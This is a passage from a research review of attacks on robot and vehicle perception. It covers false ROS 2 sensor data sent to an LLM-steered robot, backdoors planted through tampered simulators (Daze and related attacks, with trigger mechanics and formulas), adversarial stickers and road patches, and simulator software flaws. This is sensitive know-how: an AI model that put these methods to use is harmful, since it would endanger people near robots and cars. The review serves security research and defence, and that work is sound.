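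Dorzhiev (2026), in *RIPA*, writes that ROS 2 without these features "remains the common configuration in practice", but gives no count of robots. Older evidence is consistent with this claim. *Scanning the Internet for ROS* (2018) searched the public internet for robots that outsiders could reach, and Surve and colleagues put the number of exposed systems at more than 100. The paper also cites a survey in which 30% of experts from industry and universities had robots accessible from the internet. These figures are eight years old and do not show how many ROS 2 robots are exposed today.

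Dorzhiev tested false sensor data on a simulated wheeled robot steered by a language model. The attack published false distance readings from the robot's laser scanner ten times a second. The robot did what the attacker intended in every run. In one version, the readings showed a clear path ahead but obstacles in the other seven directions, and the robot stopped. The experiment used no camera images, but images published on an unprotected topic (a named message channel) would reach the model in the same way.

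Dorzhiev also points out that anyone who can publish false sensor data on such a robot can publish motion commands too. An attacker who wants to crash the robot can therefore send it motion commands, which is simpler than calculating a perturbation. Authentication would stop an outsider from publishing either false sensor data or commands.

Turning on the security features may not stop the corridor attack, which depends on injecting old messages. Surve and colleagues report that Lauser and colleagues found a flaw in the encryption protocol of DDS, the communication standard beneath ROS 2, that lets an attacker do this even when security is on.

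### False input to a learned robot policy

In an early experiment, Clark, Doran and Glisson (2018) misled the learned policy of a robotic vehicle that chose its route with Q-learning, the method on which deep Q-networks are based. Their paper, *A Malicious Attack on the Machine Learning Policy of a Robotic System*, describes the attack as indirect. According to *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ilahi, Usama and colleagues, 2020), the attacker tampered with sensor data to send the robot along false routes. The attacker needed access to the trained policy.

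Ilahi and colleagues list the experiment under manipulation of sensors and do not mention a network link. Clark's abstract doesn't specify the sensor or where the false data entered, and the paper's keywords include radio-frequency identification but no camera. The experiment is evidence that false input can redirect a learned policy, but it doesn't show that an attacker can do this by altering images in transit.

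The robot returned to the correct route once the false input stopped, as expected when an attacker changes only the observations, because the policy remains the same. Ilahi and colleagues note that such an attack may leave little or no evidence. If the images are altered on the link, any evidence would have to come from a recording of the traffic or a comparison with images stored on the robot.

Mobility Engineering Technology's *New Cyber Algorithm Shuts Down Malicious Robotic Attacks* reports that Australian researchers trained a neural network to recognise a man-in-the-middle attack on an unmanned military robot and stop the attack in seconds. That could limit a long attack, but in two seconds an attacker could alter 60 frames from a camera running at 30 frames per second. A walking robot may adjust its balance more than a hundred times a second, so it could fall before the attack is detected.

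### Where link security begins and ends

Authentication protects an image from the moment the sender calculates its tag until the receiver checks it. Radio interference inside the camera or hostile code on the robot can alter the image before it is tagged. The sender would then calculate a valid tag for the altered image, and the receiver would accept it. Signing the image at the sensor would leave less of the pipeline unprotected.

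Malware at the receiving end can also alter an image after the check. Gong and colleagues warn that a compromised cloud service could manipulate the information sent to a robot's foundation model, and a secure connection to that service would not prevent this. In September 2026, *Seeing is Not Believing*, by Shen, Geng and colleagues, confirmed on a robot arm that a protected link can deliver false camera images and joint readings as genuine if an attacker changes them before the protection begins.

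## Tampered simulators

A simulator generates the agent's images, so someone who tampers with it can set every pixel. The attacker can mislead the agent during a simulated run, and can also train it to have a hidden reaction that remains when its developers install it on a physical robot.

### Why agents learn in simulators

An agent that learns by trial and error makes many mistakes, and a simulator lets it make them quickly and without physical collisions. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small wheeled robot to wait at a junction until another robot had passed. The training took two million steps. At ten steps per second, a physical robot would have needed more than 55 hours of driving, and someone would have had to reposition it after every collision. In the simulator, a collision simply deducted 100 points and ended the attempt. The researchers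 also ran 16 copies of the simulated junction at once, and some projects run thousands.

Many developers train their agents in a simulator that someone else wrote, or on computers rented from a cloud provider. Either supplier could tamper with the images. A developer can check a camera's images against the road in front of it, but can check a simulator's images only against the program's own record of where the simulated cars were.

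### False test results

When a developer tests an agent that has finished training, a tampered simulator can mislead the agent with a universal perturbation or any other change to its images. This doesn't change the agent's policy, but it gives the developer a false result. For example, if a policy overlooks pedestrians at dusk and the simulator draws dusk too brightly, the policy passes the test and later fails on the road.

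A second simulator or recordings from a real camera could expose such a fault. If the simulator also calculates the test score, an attacker may find it simpler to falsify the score and leave the images alone.

### Backdoors and triggers

False images during training can change the policy's weights, which the developer then copies to the robot. A backdoor is behaviour planted during training that appears only when a chosen pattern, the trigger, is in view. For example, a robot might drive normally until it sees a plus-shaped object and then accelerate. Rathbun and colleagues write δ(s) for the observation s with the trigger added, and a⁺ for the target action, the one the attacker wants the agent to take.

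The poisoning rate β is the share of training steps in which the attacker inserts the trigger. At a rate of 1%, the trigger appears in about 20,000 of two million steps.

The attack success rate measures how reliably the trigger works. For an agent that chooses from a list of actions, it is the average probability of the target action when the trigger is present. A robot whose commands are continuous, such as wheel speeds between −1 and 1, will almost never match the target exactly. In that case, Rathbun and colleagues count a success when no part of the command is more than 0.2 away from it:

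$$\text{ASR} = \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\mathbb{1}\big[\,\|a^+ - \pi^+(\delta(s))\|_\infty \le 0.2\,\big]\Big]$$

Here π⁺ is the policy with the backdoor, and the symbol 𝟙 gives 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

The benign return is the average return when the trigger is absent. An attacker wants it to stay close to that of an untampered agent. A robot that always accelerates would have a perfect attack success rate, but no developer would deploy it.

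### Earlier attacks through the rewards

Three earlier backdoor attacks, TrojDRL, SleeperNets and Q-Incept, depend on the rewards. TrojDRL adds a bonus whenever the agent takes the target action with the trigger in view, and can also replace the agent's actions. SleeperNets adjusts the rewards after a run ends, when the attacker knows how it went. Q-Incept reads the rewards to learn which actions led to good or bad results, then alters both actions and rewards in the stored data. SleeperNets and Q-Incept need access to stored training data, which, according to Rathbun and colleagues, often requires malware that can reach the training computer's memory.

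The maker of a simulator often cannot see or change the reward. MuJoCo and PyBullet, two simulators common in robotics, receive an action and return the new state of the simulated world. The developer's own program then calculates the reward, for instance from the distance to the goal. The simulator's maker may not even know what task the robot is supposed to learn.

### How Daze works

Rathbun and colleagues designed an attack called Daze for a simulator maker in this position. It relies on the fact that acting at random goes badly in almost every useful task.

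The tampered simulator occasionally adds the trigger to an image. If the agent responds with the target action, the simulator does not carry it out but returns the same scene without the trigger, and the agent continues as before. If the agent does anything else, the simulator replaces the agent's commands with random ones for several steps, and for longer if the agent's response was further from the target. It marks the images during these steps with a second pattern, such as visual noise, and then returns control to the agent.

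The developer's program calculates the rewards from what happens in the simulated world, including the random movements. The agent therefore gets low rewards when it ignores the trigger, even though the attacker has not changed the rewards directly.

Suppose the robot is waiting at the junction and can expect a return of 200 if it continues sensibly, but only 120 if it first moves at random for a while. The target action is to accelerate. When the trigger appears, choosing to accelerate leads to 200 and choosing to wait leads to 120, so the agent learns to accelerate whenever it sees the trigger. It doesn't learn that this could cause a collision, because the simulator never carries out the acceleration, whereas a physical robot's motors do.

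### The two theorems

Rathbun and colleagues also prove that the attack works under an assumption about the task. Let V_π(s) be the expected return of a policy π from state s, and Q_π(s, a) the expected return if the agent takes action a first and then follows π. They call a policy reasonable if, in every state, it does better than a first action chosen uniformly at random:

$$V_\pi(s) > \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \mathcal{U}(A)}\, Q_\pi(s, a')$$

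where 𝒰(A) means that all actions are equally likely. With Π_r as the set of reasonable policies, Assumption 1 is

$$\forall \pi \notin \Pi_r \;\; \exists \pi' \in \Pi_r : \;\; \forall s \;\; V_{\pi'}(s) > V_\pi(s)$$

In words, for every policy that is not reasonable there is a reasonable one that does better in every state. Let M be the original task and M′ the same task in the tampered simulator. The theorems are:

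- **Theorem 1.** A policy that is optimal in M′ always takes the target action when the trigger is present.
- **Theorem 2.** A policy that is optimal in M′ is also optimal in M when the trigger is absent.

The proof compares ignoring the trigger with occasionally acting at random in the original task. Under Assumption 1, a policy that acts at random can't be optimal. An agent that always takes the target action at the trigger avoids the periods of random actions and can earn as much reward as it could in the untampered simulator. Every optimal policy must therefore take the target action at the trigger. Random actions never replace the ones such a policy chooses, so it must also solve the original task as well as possible.

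Rathbun and colleagues call the assumption fairly weak, but it fails if all actions are equally good in even one state. In the game Breakout, where the player keeps a ball in the air with a paddle, this happens once the last ball has fallen past the paddle. No policy can then do better than random, so no policy is reasonable. They accept that the assumption can fail in some states, but argue that the attack should still work if the agent is likely to reach other states where random actions do harm. That seems right for Breakout, where a few random moves can easily lose the ball.

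The working version also differs slightly from the one in the proof, because the agent spends an extra step looking at the same scene when it takes the target action. With a discount factor of 0.99, this makes later rewards worth 1% less, so the random spell has to lose the agent more reward than that. The theorems also apply to perfect policies, and real training finds only good ones.

### Results in simulation

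The table shows the attack success rates and average returns that Rathbun and colleagues measured over five training runs per task. Half Cheetah, Hopper and Reacher are MuJoCo movement tasks with a poisoning rate of 1%. The other four tasks are Atari games with a poisoning rate of 0.3%.

| Task | Daze | TrojDRL | SleeperNets | Q-Incept | Benign return with Daze | Return without poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
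| Half Cheetah | 92.4% | 20.3% | 3.3% | not tested | 1,628 | 1,736 |
| Hopper | 94.1% | 25.6% | 7.5% | not tested | 2,322 | 2,085 |
| Reacher | 98.5% | 65.5% | 0.0% | not tested | −5.1 | −5.4 |
| Q\*bert | 99.3% | 88.2% | 100% | 100% | 18,052 | 17,322 |
| Frogger | 99.9% | 95.7% | 100% | 99.2% | 480 | 380 |
| Pacman | 99.4% | 98.6% | 100% | 100% | 592 | 629 |
| Breakout | 97.6% | 98.5% | 100% | 100% | 466 | 477 |

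On the Atari games, Daze was almost as reliable as attacks that can read and change the rewards, and it had little effect on normal play. Its large lead over TrojDRL and SleeperNets in MuJoCo is harder to interpret, because those attacks were made for agents that choose from a list of actions. Rathbun and colleagues adapted them to continuous commands themselves, and another adaptation might have performed much better.

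Only the Atari results involve images. The trigger there was a small checkerboard in the corner of the screen. In the MuJoCo tasks, the trigger was an extra number in the agent's input. The MuJoCo results show that an agent can learn the target behaviour from random actions, but not that a network can learn to recognise the trigger in a picture.

The poisoning rate also understates how much the simulator interferes, because it leaves out the steps with random actions. Those steps made up another 2.0% of training in Half Cheetah, 0.3% in Hopper and about 0.1% to 0.2% in the Atari games. Triggering more often did not help on Hopper, where the attack's success rate stayed between 86% and 94% for poisoning rates from 0.25% to 2%, with no steady trend. Longer runs of random actions made the attack more reliable.

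The agents in the table learned with PPO, a common method that improves the policy in small steps. Deep Q-networks, which Xiao and colleagues attacked in their driving experiments, were somewhat harder to poison. At a poisoning rate of 0.3%, Daze succeeded 96.5% of the time in Q\*bert but only 74.1% in Breakout. Raising the rate to 1% in Breakout increased success to 90.1%.

### Changing nothing but pixels

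Daze changes both the images the agent sees and the actions the simulator carries out, so it is not a pure observation attack. The altered images show the agent when the trigger is present, but the agent learns the target action from the simulator's random movements.

An attacker can also plant a backdoor through the images alone, as Foley, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Execute Order 66*, showed with Atari agents. During training, an agent repeatedly calculates a gradient, which determines how to adjust its weights. The attacker calculates a second gradient, for the adjustment that would teach the unwanted behaviour, and alters the training images until the two gradients point in nearly the same direction. The attack minimises

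$$\mathcal{L}_{align} = 1 - \frac{\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{train} \cdot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{adv}}{|\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{train}|\,|\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{adv}|}$$

where θ stands for the agent's weights, L_train is its ordinary training loss, and L_adv is low when the agent does what the attacker wants. The result is 0 when the gradients point the same way and 2 when they point in opposite directions. As the agent learns its task from the altered images, it learns the unwanted behaviour too.

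In Breakout, the trigger was a translucent watermark of vertical lines over a quarter of the screen. Foley and colleagues altered 5% of the training images by at most eight brightness levels. When they later showed the watermark, the agents chose the target action with an average probability of 97% to 99.5%, depending on the action.

They also tried to make agents misbehave in one scene of Seaquest, a more complicated game. This required changing 25% of the images. With changes of up to eight levels, the agents took the target action with a probability of 66% to 93%. The attack was harder to hide, because for three of the four target actions the agents' average score fell from about 1,700 to between 840 and 950, which a developer would probably notice.

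The attacker must know the agent's current weights, since the gradients depend on them. PPO also discards old training data, so the attacker must keep producing new images as the weights change. Foley and colleagues tried to avoid needing the victim's weights by preparing the images with a different agent. They altered every training image, but the victim's probability of choosing the target action was 0% for all four actions.

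This makes the method a poor fit for someone who releases a tampered simulator and never sees the agents that train in it. A cloud provider that runs the whole training could use it. Daze doesn't need access to the agent's weights, but it has to interfere with the agent's actions as well.

Daze plants a backdoor without changing or reading the rewards. Rathbun and colleagues call it "the first and only reward-free backdoor attack", but Foley and colleagues had already planted backdoors without changing any rewards. The claim holds only if "reward-free" also means that the attacker doesn't read the rewards. An attacker who calculates the gradient of PPO's training loss has to know the rewards, because the loss depends on them.

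### From the simulator to a physical robot

Rathbun and colleagues ran their hardware tests on two robots that receive 84 × 84 depth images, in which each pixel gives a distance instead of a colour. One was the wheeled robot at the junction, a TurtleBot2. The other was a Fetch, a larger robot with an arm, which had to carry a ball on a plate to a table three metres away. The backdoor succeeded 92.3% and 93.2% of the time in simulation, although the paper lists these figures under the heading "Real World Environments".

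The researchers then installed the policies on the physical robots and hung a plus-shaped piece of foam in front of them as the trigger. Without the foam, the TurtleBot2 waited for the other robot to pass, but with it, the TurtleBot2 began to stop, then drove on and hit the other robot. The Fetch turned sharply left, crashed into a wall and dropped the ball.

The evidence consists of videos and of the speeds and turning rates recorded in two runs of each robot, one with the trigger and one without. Rathbun and colleagues give no success rate for the physical robots. They also built the simulated and real rooms to be nearly identical, with flat walls to hide the background. The demonstrations show that a backdoor from a tampered simulator can work on a real robot, but not how often it would work in a more cluttered place.

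Backdoors also differ from most observation attacks in that the attacker does not need access to the robot's camera, software or network after tampering with the training. In the foam example, the camera recorded the foam correctly, and the policy reacted to it as it had learned to.

### Success rates on a TurtleBot3

Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured success rates on a physical robot in *Diffusion-Guided Backdoor Attacks in Real-World Reinforcement Learning*. They trained policies in the Gazebo simulator and ran them on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot with a colour camera and a laser scanner. The robot had to reach a goal while avoiding obstacles. The trigger was a printed patch on the floor, and the target behaviour was to turn left, turn right, drive straight at an obstacle or stop.

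Separate control software limited the robot's speed, smoothed its movements and prevented collisions. The robot therefore might not drive into an obstacle even if a policy ordered it to. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the robot itself behaved as the attacker intended.

Their own attack uses a diffusion model, a network that produces images by gradually removing noise, to make many versions of the patch. These patches appear during training at different sizes and angles and in different light. The attacker inserts them at the 5% of steps where the outcome differed most from the agent's prediction, because these steps influence learning most. The comparison also includes BadRL, an earlier attack that poisons only the most influential states. PPO and TRPO are two related training methods.

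| Attack | PPO: reached the goal without the trigger | PPO: target behaviour with the trigger | TRPO: reached the goal without the trigger | TRPO: target behaviour with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | – | 93.4% | – |
| SleeperNets | 88.7% | 21.3% | 87.9% | 11.9% |
| TrojDRL | 85.6% | 34.5% | 82.5% | 43.9% |
| BadRL | 87.3% | 57.0% | 88.2% | 46.5% |
| Huang's attack | 89.1% | 83.5% | 90.7% | 76.3% |

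Success on the PPO policy fell from 83.5% to 43.4% when a single fixed patch replaced the varied ones, and to 56.7% without the changes in size, angle and light.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the robot's control software and the varied appearance of the real world weaken older backdoors. That is plausible, but they give no simulator results for the older attacks and did not test the robot with its control software switched off. SleeperNets reached 100% on Rathbun's Atari games but at most 7.5% on the three MuJoCo tasks, all in simulation. The TurtleBot3 uses continuous commands, as the MuJoCo tasks do, and this may be why SleeperNets did badly on the robot, rather than anything about the physical world. Huang and colleagues also don't report the number of trials behind each percentage, so it is hard to tell how much of the differences is due to chance.

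Huang's attacker also needs control over the training program, which a simulator maker lacks, because the attack trains the policy directly on the target behaviour at the poisoned steps. The experiment is therefore evidence that a backdoor can survive the move to a real robot, but not that a tampered simulator could plant one this strong. The experiment did not include Daze.

Both papers present backdoors on real robots as new. Rathbun and colleagues say theirs is the first example to the best of their knowledge. Huang and colleagues do not explicitly claim to be first, but write that existing methods had been tested only in simulation. Both papers date from 2026, and neither cites the other. Neither measures how often a backdoor planted through the simulator alone succeeds on a physical robot.

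### Looking for a tampered simulator

Someone watching the training would probably not notice Daze. Two million images shown at 30 per second make about 18.5 hours of video, and the trigger appears in about one image in a hundred, for a single step each time.

A developer who noticed the trigger might think it was part of domain randomisation, in which developers vary the lighting, textures, sensor noise and robot's movements during training so that the policy can cope with differences between the simulator and reality. Rathbun and colleagues found that bright objects made their real depth camera lose parts of the image. A simulator that imitates this fault produces images that look as odd as those with a trigger. The simulator's maker could describe the random movements as a way to prepare the policy for unreliable motors.

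Ordinary randomisation, however, does not depend on what the agent does, whereas Daze starts its random movements only after the agent has seen the trigger and failed to take the target action. A developer could record the images, commands and resulting movements and look for this connection. But the developer would not know which image feature was the trigger, and a search through many features would also find coincidental connections. The random movements become rarer as the agent learns the target action, so the clearest evidence comes from early in training.

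Testing the finished policy in another simulator would do little to reveal a backdoor, because the trigger would be absent and the policy would perform normally. Existing backdoor detectors usually need clean data for comparison, which a tampered simulator does not provide.

For now, Rathbun and colleagues recommend open-source or in-house simulators, whose code developers can inspect. Inspecting the code is better than looking at images because the code for Daze has to contain the rule that connects the trigger, the agent's command and the random movements. Domain randomisation doesn't need such a rule. But inspection only helps if the code the developer reads is the code that runs, and a cloud provider could show its customers a clean simulator and run a different one. The researchers also warn that code analysis is not infallible.

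### Security flaws in robot simulators

An attacker might also break into a legitimate simulator instead of releasing a tampered one. Official notices from 2025 and 2026 describe several flaws in NVIDIA's robotics software that could allow this. That software includes Isaac Sim, which simulates robots, and Isaac Lab, which trains them.

NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* of 14 October 2025 announced a fix for a flaw in Isaac Lab. According to AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory*, the flaw was in how Isaac Lab handled settings for SB3, a library of training algorithms.

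In December, NVIDIA disclosed a more serious flaw in how Isaac Lab loads stored data, which might let an attacker run code. OSV's *CVE-2025-33210* (2025) rates its severity at 9.0 out of 10, and MITRE's *CVE-2025-33210* (2025) adds that the attack requires some action by a user. heise online's *Security gaps* reported no signs of attacks at the time.

A week later, NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) of 23 December covered Isaac Launchable, which lets developers use both programs through a web browser. BeyondMachines' *NVIDIA Patches Critical Vulnerabilities in Isaac Launchable Platform* describes three critical flaws that could let an attacker take complete control without logging in. One was a password or similar credential written into the software. In May 2026, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24212* (2026) listed another flaw in Isaac Launchable. The product sent sensitive information without encryption,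 which might let an attacker tamper with data.

These are ordinary software flaws, and none of the notices reports altered images or a planted backdoor. The flaws still weaken the advice to rely on a trusted simulator, because an intruder could change the simulator after the developer has inspected it. However, an intruder who can run code on the training computer may not need Daze. If the developer's reward program runs on the same machine, the intruder could change the rewards directly, as TrojDRL and SleeperNets do. Daze is more useful to a supplier who has no access to the customer's computer.

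## Physical changes to the road scene

An attacker who cannot reach a vehicle's camera, software, network or simulator can still change what the vehicle drives past, for example by putting a sticker on a road sign or painting a line on the asphalt. The sticker or line has to work from many positions, in changing light, and through whatever camera the vehicle has.

### Stickers on a stop sign

The driving precedent that Xiao and colleagues cited in 2019 is the stop-sign experiment by Eykholt and colleagues. A moving car films a sign from a different distance and angle in every frame, so a pattern calculated for one photograph would soon stop working. The researchers looked for a single pattern δ that works on average over many views, by minimising

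$$\lambda\,\|M_x \cdot \delta\|_p + \mathrm{NPS} + \mathbb{E}_{x_i \sim X^V}\, J\big(f_\theta(x_i + T_i(M_x \cdot \delta)),\, y^*\big)$$

The mask M_x is 1 where stickers may go and 0 elsewhere. The first term keeps the pattern small. In the last term, J is low when the classifier f_θ gives the attacker's chosen wrong answer y\*. The average is over a set X^V of pictures, and T_i turns and scales the pattern to fit the sign in picture x_i. Some were photographs of real signs taken from various distances and angles in different light. The researchers used software to make others by changing the cropping, brightness and perspective.

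The middle term, the non-printability score, penalises colours that a printer cannot produce:

$$\mathrm{NPS} = \sum_{\hat{p} \in R(\delta)} \; \prod_{p' \in P} |\hat{p} - p'|$$

For each colour p̂ in the pattern, the formula multiplies together the distances between p̂ and each of the printable colours P. The product is zero if p̂ matches one of them. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) notes that most white-box physical attacks still combine this kind of score with an average over different views.

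To choose where to put the stickers, the researchers first calculated a pattern for the whole sign, with a penalty that concentrated the changes in a few areas. They then placed the mask over those areas and shaped it to resemble graffiti.

The researchers tested two classifiers they had built, one for American signs and one for German signs with American stop signs swapped in. In the stationary tests, they photographed the sign from 15 positions between 1.5 and 12 metres away. In the driving tests, a phone in a car filmed the last 75 metres or so at up to 20 miles per hour, and the classifier was run on every tenth frame. An attack succeeded if the classifier classified the sign as the speed limit the attacker had chosen.

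| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Success, stationary | Success, driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole sign | American | 100% | 100% |
| Black and white stickers | American | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers | German | 80% | 87.5% |
| Stickers resembling written graffiti | American | 66.7% | – |

Some successes were narrow, such as one position from which the American classifier gave the speed limit a probability of 39% and the stop sign 30%. The attackers knew the weights of both classifiers and cropped the sign out of each picture by hand. When the cropping was partly random, the stickers produced the chosen speed limit in about 70% of cases on the American classifier and 60% on the German one. Counting all wrong answers, the error rates were 90% and 100%, respectively.

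A car has to find a sign in the picture before classifying it. Programs that do both are called detectors. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) states its finding in its title. Eykholt and colleagues replied that an improved version of their method could fool the detector YOLO.

### Scene attacks and pipeline attacks

The table compares a change to the scene with a change to the image inside the pipeline.

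| | Scene attack | Pipeline attack |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A sign, road or other object on the route | The camera, the vehicle's software or its data link |
| Control over pixels | Only where the object appears, within the limits of paint, print and light | From rough stripes with radio interference to exact values with malware |
| Persistence | Affects every passing vehicle until someone removes it | Affects chosen vehicles while the attacker keeps access |
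| Visibility | People at the scene can see it | The road looks normal |
| Traces | The object itself, and accurate video of it | Possibly malware, network records or copies of a frame that differ |

A sticker needs no further work once it is in place, but it cannot adapt to what a vehicle does or target one car among many that use the same software. After an accident, investigators could photograph the sticker and test it on the car's software, whereas malware might have deleted itself by then.

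For attacks that are harder to classify, one useful test is whether a second camera next to the first would also receive the altered light. If someone projects a false speed limit onto a sign, both cameras film it, so it is a scene attack, even though the sign is unchanged once the projector is off. If the projector shines into one camera's lens, as in the experiments of Man and colleagues, the second camera still gets a normal view, so it is a pipeline attack.

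A screen beside the road also counts as a scene attack. Unlike a sticker, it lets the attacker change the picture as the vehicle approaches. A sticker on the lens affects only one camera, so it is a pipeline attack even though it needs no electronics. The lens sticker travels with the vehicle, and Li and colleagues point out that the attacker doesn't have to alter each object that the classifier should misread.

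Some cameras record infrared light that people cannot see, so a second camera is a more reliable check on the scene than a person standing by the road.

### How the camera changes the pattern

A sticker's pattern has to survive the lens, the sensor and the image processor, and distance alone removes much of its detail. In a full-HD camera with a 60-degree horizontal field of view, a stop sign 76 centimetres wide covers about 126 of the 1,920 columns at 10 metres and 42 at 30 metres. If the software shrinks the frame to 84 columns, the sign is 5.5 pixels wide at 10 metres and less than 2 pixels wide at 30 metres.

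The driving agent that Xiao and colleagues attacked works with images so small that stickers on a sign would hardly be visible. A change to the road surface would have more effect because the road fills more of the image.

The image processor changes what remains. Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021), in *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, showed that a pattern can fool a classifier behind one processor but not behind another. They used two commercial ISPs, the Arm Mali C71 and the Movidius Myriad 2, and two simple software ones. The commercial ISPs do not reveal how they work, so the researchers trained a neural network to imitate each one and calculated gradients through the imitation. They then minimised

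$$\mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta),\, t\big) + \sum_{i} \lambda_i\, \mathcal{L}\big(f_i(x+\delta),\, f_i(x)\big)$$

Here f is the targeted ISP combined with the classifier, and t is the wrong answer the attacker wants. Each f_i combines the same classifier with another ISP. The first term makes the attack work on the targeted ISP, and the second keeps the classifier's answers unchanged for the other ISPs.

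Patterns made without the second term succeeded about 94% of the time on the chosen commercial ISP and caused errors 28% to 34% of the time on the other one. Patterns made with it succeeded 92% to 94% of the time on the chosen ISP and caused errors less than 5% of the time on the other.

In these tests, Phan and colleagues added the patterns to the raw sensor data, so the patterns didn't have to pass through a lens. In a separate experiment, they showed altered pictures on a monitor and filmed them through two different lenses, with the same ISP behind both. The attack succeeded about 90% of the time with the intended lens and less than 10% with the other. Each pattern was made for one still picture, which is much easier than making one that works for every view of an approaching sign.

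An attacker with a sticker usually wants a pattern that works on any passing car. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection*, designed a printed patch that hides the person carrying it from the detector YOLOv5. One part of their program changes the patch to hide the person, while another changes six colour and noise settings of a simulated image signal processor (ISP) to make the person visible again. The researchers then took 20 pictures of the patch with each of two ordinary cameras and four phones.

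| Patch | Lowest success on any camera | Highest success on any camera | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AdvPatch, an earlier attack | 0% (iPhone) | 35% (Canon) | 17.5% |
| Wei's patch, designed without the simulated ISP | 55% | 85% | 70% |
| Wei's patch, full method | 90% | 100% | 95.8% |

The simulated ISP made the patch more reliable, but the version without it already averaged 70%, so most of the lead over AdvPatch must come from something else.

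Wei and colleagues tested eight patches in simulation, without an image signal processor (ISP) and with four ISP settings. Success was higher with the ISP in 31 of the 32 comparisons. Even a patch of random noise hid more people with the ISP, so the processing may have made people harder to detect in general. These results give little support to the paper's conclusion that image processing weakens attacks and so acts as a natural defence. The photographs are better evidence that an attack's success depends on the camera than that processing protects the detector.

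Patterns designed in a simulator can also work less well in the real world. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) describes a vehicle camouflage designed in the driving simulator CARLA and tested on a 1:18 scale model car. On the model car, it succeeded 66% to 73% of the time, depending on the type of network, which was less often than in simulation. The researchers attribute the decline mainly to differences between the simulated and real scenes.

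### From a misread image to a wrong manoeuvre

An error in recognising a sign or a lane becomes dangerous only if it changes how the vehicle moves. *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019) describes tests of this in the CARLA driving simulator, using networks that turn camera images directly into driving commands. Boloor, Garimella and colleagues painted one or two black lines, similar to skid marks, on the road and varied their position, size and angle.

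To push the car to the right, they looked for the lines that maximise the sum of its steering angles while the lines are in view:

$$\max_{l,\,\delta} \; \sum_{i=0}^{\Delta} \theta_{F_l + i}$$

Here l is the position of the lines, δ is their shape, F_l is the first frame that shows them, and Δ is the number of further frames that show them. Minimising the same sum pushes the car to the left.

The attack needs no gradients, but each trial requires a simulated drive of 20 to 40 seconds, so 500 trials at 30 seconds each take just over four hours. Boloor and colleagues therefore used Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier trials to predict the results of untested lines, then tests the line with the largest expected improvement.

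Right turns were the easiest to disrupt. The researchers' analysis suggests that the network responded to the lines partly as if they were a kerb or barrier in a left turn, and steered sharply left. Driving straight was the hardest to disrupt, but the more efficient search found successful attacks there too. The researchers also found lines that made the car follow a path they had chosen, for example to the left when it should have turned right.

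Many newer driving agents use a conventional controller to turn the network's output into steering and throttle commands. In six of the nine open-source agents examined in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025), that output is a set of waypoints, which are points on the path the car should follow. Some agents also compare the waypoints with the planned GPS route and steer towards the next point on the route if the two differ too much.

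Wong and colleagues placed patches in CARLA and tested them on three complete agents without changing any of the agents' code. The attacker knew the weights of the image network but had no access to the controller or the GPS rules. To stop a car that uses waypoints, they chose the patch that makes this sum as small as possible:

$$A = \sum_{i} \|(x_i, y_i)\|^2$$

The car is at the point (0, 0), so waypoints close to that point make it stay where it is. These stopping attacks often worked on several agents. Steering attacks needed more adjustment to each agent, because the controller or the GPS rule could override the network's wrong output. The GPS rule replaces the steering angle, so it does not correct a false instruction to stop, which may be part of the reason stopping attacks worked more widely.

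In systems with a separate object detector, a missed object may not affect the driving. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) examined three attacks on four detectors together with the tracking, planning and control programs that use their results. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), it found that an attack can make the detector miss an object more than 70% of the time and still not affect the driving. For instance, a tracking program may keep track of a pedestrian whom the detector misses for a few frames. However, the 2026 paper also reports that Sato and colleagues used patches on the road to make lane-keeping systems leave their lane faster than a driver could react.

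*Off the Rails* (2026) tests programs that plan a car's path against two kinds of attack, physical changes to the scene and digital changes to the image. A patch designed to work across many scenes lowered the performance of one planner, GTRS-Dense, by at most 3.3%, while digital changes damaged its performance substantially. The paper attributes the difference to the limits of a single patch and does not consider the planner robust. Because the tests used recorded drives, a planner's mistake could not change the next image.

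*Beyond Crash* (2026) describes a test in which patches changed the steering of a physical vehicle. The vehicle was instructed to drive straight, and the attackers switched between patches for left, straight and right. In the first of two test environments, the average steering angle was 1.4 degrees without an attack, 20.5 degrees to the left with the left patch, and 13.1 degrees to the right with the right patch. The straight patch brought the angle close to zero. In the second environment, the right patch produced an average angle of 10 degrees.

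The attackers designed the patches to tolerate changes in brightness, contrast, size and blur. They switched between the patches in a fixed order, so this test does not show whether they could have reacted to the vehicle's movements and steered it to a particular place.

### Traffic signs and commercial cars

Manufacturers keep commercial cars' software secret, so an attacker normally has to prepare a pattern on a publicly available neural network and hope it also works on the car. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that printed signs consistently fooled a commercial car's perception system in real driving conditions. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues ran a broader test on four 2023 and 2024 car models from leading brands.

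The researchers reproduced three published attacks designed to hide a sign, including the stickers of Eykholt and colleagues, and prepared each on two public detectors. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, which gave 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign. They tested each combination in three drives on the roof of a car park, in sunshine and at 5 miles per hour.

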